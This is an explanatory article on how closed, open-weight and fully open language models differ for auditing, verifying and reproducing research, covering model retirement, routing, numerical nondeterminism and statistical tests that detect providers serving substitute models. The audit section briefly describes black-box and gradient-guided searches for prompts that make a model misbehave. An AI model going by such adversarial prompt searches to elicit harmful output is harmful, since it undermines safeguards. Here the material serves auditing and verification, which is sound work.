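# Closed-weight and open-weight models: auditing, verifying and reproducing AI research

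## What closed, open-weight and fully open models let an outsider see

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends mainly on its weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that its developer set by training it on a very large collection of documents. Researchers study these models and increasingly use them as tools for other research. Developers offer them on very different terms. Some keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and a few also publish the training data and training code. These terms largely determine what another researcher can later re-run, inspect, modify or check.

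A closed model is one whose weights the developer withholds, so outsiders can use it only through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's computers. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's whole probability distribution for any input. A fully open model is an open-weight model whose developer also releases the training data, the training code and usually some checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

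### One question, step by step

*Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, includes the example question "What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462?"

A tokenizer first cuts this question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. Depending on the tokenizer, "1071" might become one token or several. The model then converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the constants in that arithmetic, and the activations are the intermediate results, which change with every question.

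Out of the last layer comes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into token probabilities. If token *i* has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, is a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. Suppose that only three tokens were in the running for the next place, "21" with a score of 5, "7" with a score of 2 and "3" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "21" has a probability of about 94%. At a temperature of 2 it has about 74%.

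The software then chooses a token, a step called sampling that is not part of the weights. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, known as top-p. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. Because of the random draw, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

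A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer. To find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, it would work through Euclid's algorithm: 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21. The model produces both the working and the answer token by token, with a marker between them, so whoever runs the software can show the working, shorten it or drop it.

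A commercial product usually has more components around the model. Michaelov and colleagues list system prompts (instructions the provider places before the user's question), filters, web search, customization for the individual user and sometimes additional models. Someone who types the question into a chat page and gets 21 may be seeing the model's own arithmetic or the output of a calculator the model called, and the page may not show which.

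| Step | Chat page | API | Downloaded weights | Fully open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding instructions and tools | Provider's, mostly hidden | User adds instructions; provider's filters remain | User's choice | User's choice |
| Tokens | Hidden | Counted for billing | Visible | Visible |
| Weights | Hidden | Hidden, though some APIs offer fine-tuning | Visible and changeable | The same, plus checkpoints |
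| Activations | Hidden | Hidden | Visible and changeable | The same, at each released checkpoint |
| Token probabilities | Hidden | Sometimes, for the top few tokens | Complete | Complete |
| Sampling | Fixed by provider | Sometimes adjustable | User's choice | User's choice |
| Chain of thought | At provider's discretion | Often a summary or nothing | Complete | Complete |
| Answer | After provider's filters | After provider's filters | Straight from the model | Straight from the model |
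| Training data and code | Hidden | Hidden | Usually hidden | Visible |

(Fine-tuning, in the third row, is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.)

The API column is the least settled, since a provider can add or remove features from one model to the next. Lately the large American companies have been removing them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced token probabilities for Gemini models on one of Google's platforms, which let users see the probability of the chosen token and its main alternatives. A year later, a reply to J_Kvt's question on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, confirmed that the 3.x models no longer return them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out temperature, top-p and token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering,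 and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* has a similar rule for temperature and top-p. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the token-probability field as always empty for developers who call Claude through OpenAI's software.

The table's two right-hand columns differ in the last row. A researcher who has only the weights can study in as much detail as they like how the model computes the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, but needs access to the training data to find out whether it included this problem.

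Many companies host open-weight models and sell access to them. A researcher who uses such a service sees only what the API shows, but unlike with a closed model, someone else can download the same weights and examine the model further.

### Audit, verification and reproducibility

People who ask for openness in AI research often want auditing, verification or reproducibility, but they do not always say which. An audit is an examination of a model or a piece of research by someone who did not produce it. Verification means checking that a specific claim is true, for instance that a named model produced a given output. Reproducibility means that others can repeat a study with the same model and method and get the same result.

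Suppose a research group reports that a model solved 90 out of 100 problems like the one above. Another group reproduces the study if it gives the same model the same 100 problems, with the same settings, and again finds about 90 correct. To verify that the original answers came from the named model, and not from a cheaper one the provider had substituted, someone would need evidence about the original run, such as a trustworthy log. An auditor would ask wider questions, such as whether the problems were in the training data and whether the grading script counted blank answers as correct.

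Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. If the grading script is faulty, every group that uses it will reproduce the same wrong figure. With a good log, an outsider can verify which model ran even after the provider has retired it and nobody can repeat the study. An auditor may find the fault in the grading script by reading it, without running any model.

### How much an auditor can reach

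In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe audits of AI systems as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by measuring models and methods against specific criteria. They take their basic levels of auditor access from software testing and add two of their own.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. That is enough to run a set of test questions or to search for prompts that make the model misbehave, either by hand or automatically, using only the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities or some of its activations. How much the auditor can see varies. An auditor who can see token probabilities, for example, can use them to guide the search for bad prompts.

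White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Gradients measure how much the output would shift if a particular weight or input changed slightly. An auditor can use them to calculate which change to a prompt will do the most damage, while a black-box auditor has to guess. Casper and colleagues also define *de facto* white-box access, which lets the auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy the weights. An auditor can have this access while the model stays closed to everyone else.

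Outside-the-box access is access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. It is best treated as separate from access to the model itself, since an auditor might have a developer's complete training records but be unable to query the model, or the reverse. It also comes in degrees, from a model card, the short summary that developers commonly publish with a model, to the full record of training and testing.

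These levels match the kinds of release fairly well. A chat page or an API gives black-box access, though an API that returns token probabilities gives limited grey-box access. The changes at Google described above therefore moved users of newer Gemini models down a level. Downloaded weights give white-box access to anyone with the hardware. A fully open release adds much outside-the-box information, but seldom all of it. A public dataset, for example, doesn't show how a company has deployed the model or what its staff found when they tested it.

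### Degrees of openness

Closed, open-weight and fully open are convenient names for parts of a scale, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides into six levels, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the system, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher. The next level is staged release, in which the developer releases a system gradually, as OpenAI did when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Hosted access, through a chat page or something similar, is the level after that, followed by API access. Downloadable systems are more open still, though the developer withholds some component, often the training data. Fully open systems, such as the BLOOM model that more than a thousand researchers built together, are at the other end. Systems can move along the scale.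 GPT-2 has long been downloadable, and the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service. At the intermediate levels, a developer may also restrict access to chosen users, though Solaiman points out that this works poorly for downloads because people share files.

The phrase "open source" causes much confusion because, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) observes, people commonly use it for both open-weight and fully open models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the phrase more strictly. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) classifies a model as closed, open-weight or open source according to which of three main components (training data, weights and code) a user can get. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source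 AI Definition, users must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. For a system to qualify, its developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

That last condition lets a developer who cannot share some of the training data describe them in detail instead. A model can therefore count as open source under this definition without being fully open in the sense used here.

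As of late 2026, the main closed models are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the Chinese families Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen as open-weight, along with Meta's Llama and Muse. Its examples of models with published data and code include OLMo from the research institute Ai2, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and SmolLM from the company Hugging Face. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between these two groups because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the training data. The same company can release both closed and open-weight models, as OpenAI did when it published the open-weight gpt-oss.

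Open-weight licences differ in what they allow. DeepSeek publishes its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them. A business that wants to serve Kimi K3 to customers needs a separate agreement with the developer once its revenue passes $20 million. Both models are open-weight, but neither is open source by the Open Source Initiative's standard. DeepSeek's licence would meet that standard, but DeepSeek has not released the training data and code.

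Finally, not everyone who can download a model can afford to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even when compressed. These cost about $200,000, not including the servers. A researcher without that money can rent machines by the hour, choose a smaller model, or query someone else's copy through an API and see only what the API returns.

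## Re-running a study when the model can change

To repeat a study, a second group needs the model that the first group used. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but a closed model is available only for as long as its developer serves it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model that wrote computer code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 papers on one preprint server that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI soon said it would keep supporting Codex for researchers, but they had to apply, and the access was temporary. Everyone else was to move to GPT-3.5. As AI Snake Oil pointed out, a researcher who repeated a Codex experiment on a newer model and got a different result could not tell whether the models differed or the original paper was wrong.

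Michaelov and colleagues develop this complaint into a general argument about what scientists can infer from closed models. They consider research whose conclusions should hold beyond the particular run, and divide it by aim. Model evaluation tests what a model does with a given input. Model comparison does the same for two or more models. Model interpretability is the attempt to explain the behaviour by looking at the model's internal states or tracing the effects of its design and training data.

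All of this work relies on three assumptions that usually go unstated: the model will be the same next month as it is today, the answers come from the model and not from the system around it, and researchers can see whatever information their question requires. Closed models undermine all three, creating what Michaelov and colleagues call the versioning, credit assignment and information restriction problems.

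### Versions that change or disappear

The name ChatGPT refers to a product that OpenAI updates regularly and has sometimes updated without announcing it. Even a more specific name can cover several models. GPT-4o, for instance, had three dated versions, and a developer who requested "GPT-4o" without a date got whichever version was the default at the time.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known evidence that versions differ. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with instructions to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had largely stopped showing its working, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version of GPT-4 labelled 99.7%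 of the numbers composite. Because half the numbers were prime, this would give a score of about 50% regardless of the model's ability to identify primes.

The first version of the study had reported a more dramatic change, with GPT-4's accuracy falling from 97.6% to 2.4% on a set of 500 numbers, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's main objection, in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, was that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried the same models on 500 composite numbers and concluded that none of the models was testing for divisors. The March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 nearly always guessed "composite", so a test made up only of primes made a change in the usual guess look like a loss of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor found evidence of a change only in GPT-4's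 behaviour, which cheap and frequent fine-tuning can alter, and not in its capabilities, which a model acquires in its long and expensive initial training.

The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from the revised version of Chen and colleagues' paper, which added composites. The two tests used different composites, which could explain why the March model scored 84.0% in this one but appeared always to guess "prime" in Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. A model that labelled numbers with small factors composite and all others prime would do well on Chen and colleagues' set and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

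Michaelov and colleagues cite this test as evidence of variation of "up to 60%". In the revised figures, the variation is 33 percentage points for GPT-4 and 27 for GPT-3.5, which is still large enough to support their point. Whether GPT-4 had lost an ability or only a tendency to answer in a certain way, anyone who repeated a March experiment in June would have got a different result.

Chen and colleagues could make their comparison because OpenAI offered both versions under dated names. In 2023 it kept such versions for only three months. Providers now keep them for longer, though not indefinitely:

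- OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. GPT-5 and o3 shut down on 11 December 2026 after six months' notice. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 follow on 14 January 2027 after three, and a thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complains that this is "without required notice". Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.
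- Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and lists an earliest retirement date for each active model. For recent models this is about a year after release. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers thereby lose access to models "for ongoing and comparative studies".
- Google Cloud announces a retirement date for a Gemini model once the next stable version is out, and closes the old one to new users a month before that date. The first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro lasted exactly a year. Google also offers names that automatically switch to the newest stable version, which suits an app developer and is a trap for a researcher.

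A company can retire a model from its chat page and its API at different times. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026 but stayed on the API, where it is due to run until April 2027. Researchers therefore have less time to re-run a study of how people use the model in ChatGPT than one that uses it through the API.

A developer can retire a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It stops serving older models because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. The one exception is Claude Opus 3, which was formally retired in January 2026 but, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, remains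 available to paying chat users and, on request, through the API. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models. Researchers could therefore repeat an old experiment on most retired Claude models only if Anthropic allowed it.

Michaelov and colleagues would accept a closed model as stable if its provider let users choose an exact version, kept old versions available for a reasonable period and gave trustworthy assurances of both. They know of no provider that does all this. Dated model names and minimum lifetimes partly meet the first two conditions. For the third, outsiders mostly have to trust the company that the model behind a name has not changed, although statistical tests can sometimes detect an unannounced change.

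### Answers from a product, not a model

The credit assignment problem arises from the software that providers put around a closed model. If a chatbot does well at arithmetic, a researcher cannot tell whether to credit the language model or a hidden calculator. Michaelov and colleagues point out that subtler components, such as hidden instructions, matter too. Language models are very sensitive to small differences in wording, so a researcher who types identical questions into two products with different hidden instructions is not giving them the same test.

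Routing, in which a product chooses between several models, makes this worse. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Suppose, hypothetically, that the strong model would get 90% of a set of questions right, the weaker one would get 60%, and the safeguards divert one question in ten. If the diverted questions are no harder than the rest, the measured score is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%, which matches neither model's own score. If the company later adjusts the safeguards to divert one question in fifty, the score rises to 89.4% even though neither model has changed.

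A provider could solve this by offering the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. Otherwise, researchers can treat the whole product as what they are testing. This is legitimate if the product doesn't change, but it won't show why one product beats another. Someone with the weights can run the model alone, or build a system around it in which every part is known.

### Missing probabilities

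Restricted access to information would remain a problem even if a provider froze its product and documented every component. A closed model returns text, but many standard tests need the model's token probabilities.

Linguists, for example, test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one. With a closed model, they have to ask it which sentence is correct. This is a different test because the result also depends on how well the model answers questions about language, and it tends to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Michaelov and colleagues give another example, in which a camper who has forgotten a pillow fills an old sweater with something. Leaves would be odd but possible, and water would be impossible. A researcher wants to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher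 probability than "water", but a closed model shows only its first choice, which may be neither.

Asking the model to state its own probabilities is a poor substitute, because the figures it writes may not match those it computes. Some APIs return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1 that gives them for tokens the user chooses. Without those probabilities, researchers have to grade the model's text. Exact matching, similarity scores and grading by a second model all have known faults, and human graders have biases.

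### What closed models are good enough for

Michaelov and colleagues summarize their argument in a table of research goals. A closed model is sufficient for two of them: showing that some system can do a task, and producing candidate solutions that someone can check by other means. It is sufficient for evaluation only in principle, once the researcher has solved the versioning problem. Comparison also requires solving the credit assignment problem, and explaining behaviour from outputs alone requires solving all three problems. A closed model is not sufficient for mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings. An open-weight model is sufficient for every other goal in the table, but for mechanistic interpretability it sometimes needs to come with its training data or code.

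The two goals at the top cover much valuable work. A computer-checked mathematical proof is correct whichever model wrote it, and remains correct after the model is withdrawn. If a chatbot gives one user dangerous advice, the transcript shows that this can happen, and the company can take it seriously without anyone reproducing it. Closed models are also the right choice for studying how AI affects people, because they are the systems people use. An experiment on whether ChatGPT changes its users' opinions would gain little from replacing ChatGPT with a model that few people use.

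Researchers also object that the best models are closed. Michaelov and colleagues reply that comparisons with closed models suffer from all the problems above, so reported performance alone is not a good reason to choose one. This is persuasive when rival products differ by two or three points. It is less persuasive for large effects that appear in closed models from several companies and persist across versions, since such effects are unlikely to depend on one unrecorded setting. Other groups can confirm such a finding even though they cannot repeat the original experiment.

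Researchers who lack the hardware or expertise to run an open-weight model can use a commercial host or one of two free public services, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart. Both services let them work with the internal states of widely used models.

### Why identical weights give different answers

Holding the weights fixed removes the largest source of change, but two runs of the same model can still produce different text. The most familiar reason is sampling, which a researcher can control by fixing the seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) or by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token. The output can still vary after that, although many people assume it can't. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the randomness that a seed controls from numerical effects, which remain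 even when the seed is fixed.

The numerical effects come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Real machines keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of these additions for every token.

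Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the order of the additions changes mainly because of batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on how many there are. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. When the lab sent one request to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, it got 80 different answers, which agreed for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge. The paper also shows that a common explanation, that the many processors on a graphics chip (GPU) finish at unpredictable times, is mostly wrong. The same multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one GPU, gave identical results down to the last bit.

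These discrepancies are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software picked the more likely word each time, so the two runs chose different words, and the answers diverged from there because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

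Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 under twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. The length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The two models that did not write long chains of thought varied by less than 2 points, because they had fewer tokens over which to diverge. These runs used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation in AIME accuracy almost disappeared.

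Hosting services also introduce differences by quantizing models, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. Unlike batching, quantization changes the weights themselves. Two companies may offer a model under the same name but run it at different precisions, and fixing the seed or the order of addition will not remove that difference.

Engineers can remove most of the numerical variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Software from Thinking Machines Lab that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size made all 1,000 answers identical, though its first version ran 61.5% slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. Both methods make a model repeatable on one type of GPU, but results can still differ between types. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM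 Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by fixing the order of every addition in a model's linear layers, which do most of the computation, and using only arithmetic that a published standard specifies exactly. Three generations of Nvidia GPU then gave identical bits in all seven test cases. The attention step and a few others still run on ordinary software, so the guarantee does not yet cover a whole model.

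A user of a commercial API cannot do any of this. According to Michaelov and colleagues, no closed provider offers fully repeatable output, even when its API lets users change some sampling settings.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference and for studying the spread of a model's answers. This seems right for most scientific claims. A statement that a model solves 90% of some class of problems is about its average performance, and a single run can misrepresent that average even if it can be repeated exactly. Exact repetition matters more when someone has to reconstruct one particular answer, as in a legal dispute or the search for a bug. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities rather than text between runs, which reveals numerical differences before they become large enough to change a word.

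### The same study a year later

Suppose a research group gave several models 100 problems on greatest common divisors at temperature 0 in November 2025, and each model solved 90. A second group repeated the study in December 2026, and each model solved 75. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of 15 on 100 problems.

One of the models was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic retired it on 30 November 2026, so requests for it through Anthropic's API fail. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for models on its cloud service and may still offer it. Otherwise, the second group has to use the recommended replacement, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and cannot set the temperature to 0 because Anthropic's current API rejects that setting. The score of 75 then measures Sonnet 5.5's performance. The earlier figure may have been correct, or the first group may have made a grading mistake. The second group can investigate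 this only if the first group saved the model's answers.

With an open-weight model, the second group can download the same files and look for the cause. It first checks that its copy matches the original, then runs the problems several times with the first group's number format, batch size and type of GPU. If the scores return to about 90, the set-up caused the drop. If they stay near 75, the group can compare the two sets of answers problem by problem and will probably find a difference in the prompts or the grading.

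The prompts can differ in ways that neither group intended. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the instructions, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts. For this reason alone, up to 37.6% of the outputs differed between GPUs. Repeating a study a year later would change the prompts in the same way.

Open weights help much less with replication if the original researchers used them through a hosting service without recording the details. Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, chose four open-weight models so that others could replicate the work, then queried them through company APIs. A few early requests for one model went to a different host, which ran it at 8-bit precision. Some requests for another went to an endpoint with the name of a later release,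 though Hung regards the weights as the same. Hung accessed a third model through a name ending in "latest". Hung reports all this, including the version that "latest" referred to at the time, so a reader can reconstruct most of the set-up.

With a fully open model, the second group can also search the training data for the 100 problems. If most of them appear there with their answers, a score of 90 may reflect memorization more than skill at arithmetic, even if the second group reproduces it exactly.

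### What a paper should record

In the *Nature Reviews Psychology* comment *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) advise psychologists to prioritize open models and to standardize how they report their use of any model. The behavioural and social sciences already have one such standard, *GUIDE-LLM*. Researchers fill it in with brief, specific information about how they used language models, with separate entries for models that served different purposes.

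Michaelov and colleagues offer a shorter checklist. Researchers first state whether any main result depends on a model's behaviour holding beyond the study. If so, they state whether readers can obtain the identical system and whether enough is known about it to support the claim. If readers can't obtain it, the researchers need a strong justification, such as that the study is about a widely used product. In Michaelov and colleagues' view, reviewers may reject a paper that uses closed models without justifying its conclusions in this way.

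For numerical variation, Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a temperature above 0, with the mean accuracy, the average answer length and error bars. Researchers who can afford only one run at temperature 0 should use 32-bit arithmetic. Together with the cases above, this advice suggests the following minimum:

| Item | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Full dated name; chat page or API | Exact release, source, download date and a stored copy |
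| Time | Date of every run | Date of every run |
| Prompt | Everything the researcher sent | The complete text after the template has filled in its parts |
| Settings | Every setting the API accepts | Temperature, top-p, seed and length limit |
| Computation | Seldom available | Number format, quantization, GPU type and count, batch size, software versions |
| Results | Number of runs, spread and all raw answers | Number of runs, spread and all raw answers |

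Raw answers matter most for closed models, because nobody can generate them again after the provider retires the model. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the responses. Both versions of GPT-3.5 that they tested are no longer available, but anyone who doubts the prime-number result can still read the responses.

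## Verifying which model ran and how it was trained

Even researchers who carefully record a model's name and date usually rely on the provider's word that this model wrote the answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and 187 academic papers that used them. They tested eight models at each of three services with a fingerprint test, which sends selected questions and compares the answers with those of known models. The models failed 11 of the 24 tests. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, so a paper that used "GPT-5" through either service may report GLM-4-9B's behaviour instead.

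Claims about training are harder to check, because training ends before outsiders see the model. A developer may say that it trained a model only on certain documents, but the finished weights do not come with a record that proves it.

### Checking a file and checking a service

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can check them with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to build another file with the same hash. If the downloaded file's hash matches the one the developer published, the file is identical to the developer's.

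A matching hash identifies the file on the researcher's own disk, but not the model a hosting company runs. A company could publish the correct hash and still save money by running a quantized copy or a smaller model from the same family. Its customers see only the answers, and Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that simple checks on answers work badly. Prompting a model for its name may reveal its family but seldom its size, and a hidden instruction can change the name it gives. Software that recognizes models by their style could not tell 8-bit copies from the originals. Comparing answers word for word also failed. In a test of 100 questions with greedy sampling, no commercial host's answers all matched those of a local copy, because of the numerical effects described in the previous section.

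### Comparing two samples of answers

A better approach is to compare many answers at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from an API and from a reference copy of the model, then test whether the two samples differ by more than chance would explain. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

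Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference model, y and y′ are two answers from the API, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is an average over many draws. If the API serves the reference model, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, and the terms cancel. Gao and colleagues got the best results when k counted the positions at which two answers had the same token.

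Suppose the prompt is a request for a prime number below ten and every answer is one token long, so k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference returns 7 in 60% of cases, 5 in 30% and 3 in 10%. The API returns 7 in 40%, 5 in 30% and 3 in 30%.

- Two reference answers match with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46.
- Two API answers match with probability 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34.
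- One answer from each source match with probability 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.36.

The MMD is therefore 0.46 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.08. When k is this simple, the MMD equals the squared distance between the two tables of frequencies, here 0.2² + 0² + 0.2² = 0.08. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this shortcut to test models that call software tools.

To find out whether 0.08 is a large distance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. With ten answers from each source in the proportions above, 84% of all possible splits give a distance of 0.08 or more, so the gap is not evidence of a difference. With 100 answers from each source, fewer than 1% of splits do, and the auditor can conclude that the API is serving something different.

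In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test of Gao and colleagues had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. They then tested 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one model, at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, some by as much as if the company had substituted a different model. The test does not identify the cause, which might be quantization, a different sampling method or a bug. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

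### When only some of the answers are fake

A dishonest provider can avoid detection by using a substitute model for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantized model wrote 20% of the answers, the MMD test detected the substitution no more often than it raised false alarms. Detection is harder still because honest providers choose their own temperatures, hidden instructions and penalties for repeated words, and seldom document them. A test loose enough to allow for these differences may also miss a substitute model.

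Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, get round this by scoring each answer separately. They feed the answer to their own copy of the claimed model and measure how much each token surprises it. The surprisal s of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. At each position the model's probabilities also determine the average surprisal H to expect and its variance σ². The score of the whole answer is

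z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

with both sums running over its tokens. An answer whose total surprisal is 12 above the expected level, with a standard deviation of 3, scores 4. An unusual temperature shifts all the scores together, so the method first finds the temperature that brings them closest to zero overall. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would produce. In one set of tests the limit was 7 answers out of 200.

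With 200 requests, of which a substitute answered about 10%, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and the median was 99%. It flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 7% of audits. An audit cost less than 16 cents and took a few minutes on one GPU. The MMD test and an older test based on ranks, which Mei and colleagues adapted and calibrated on the same honest settings, detected no substitutions. But the method depends on the auditor including the right honest settings in the calibration. When Mei and colleagues left out repetition penalties, it flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time in one set of tests. It can also miss substitutions between closely related models. In one setting, it never detected Qwen3.6-27B answering 10% of requests in place of its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, even with 400 requests.

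*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another test that can distinguish a change of settings from a change of model. The test flagged a modest temperature change in only 8% of cases.

Tests of this kind cover only the answers that the auditor samples. A provider who recognizes the auditor's questions can send them to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Auditors can make their questions harder to recognize by using ordinary ones, but a user still can't tell which model wrote a particular answer.

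### The reference copy

All these tests require a trustworthy copy of the claimed model. The MMD test uses sample answers from the copy, and Mei and colleagues' method uses its token probabilities over the whole vocabulary. According to *DiFR* (2025), the rank-based test typically uses 100 answers from the local copy for each prompt. Anyone with enough hardware can produce these answers and probabilities from open weights.

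For a closed model, the best available reference is the company's own API, which Zhang and colleagues used. Comparing answers against it can reveal a substitution by a reseller, but not one by the company. If OpenAI itself sent some GPT-5 requests to a cheaper model, the official answers would change, and a reseller who passed requests on faithfully would still match them. An auditor can also compare this month's answers with a sample saved last month, which can reveal a change but not which version is the genuine model. Comparing token probabilities, the most sensitive software check that Cai and colleagues examined, has the same limitation, and several companies no longer return them.

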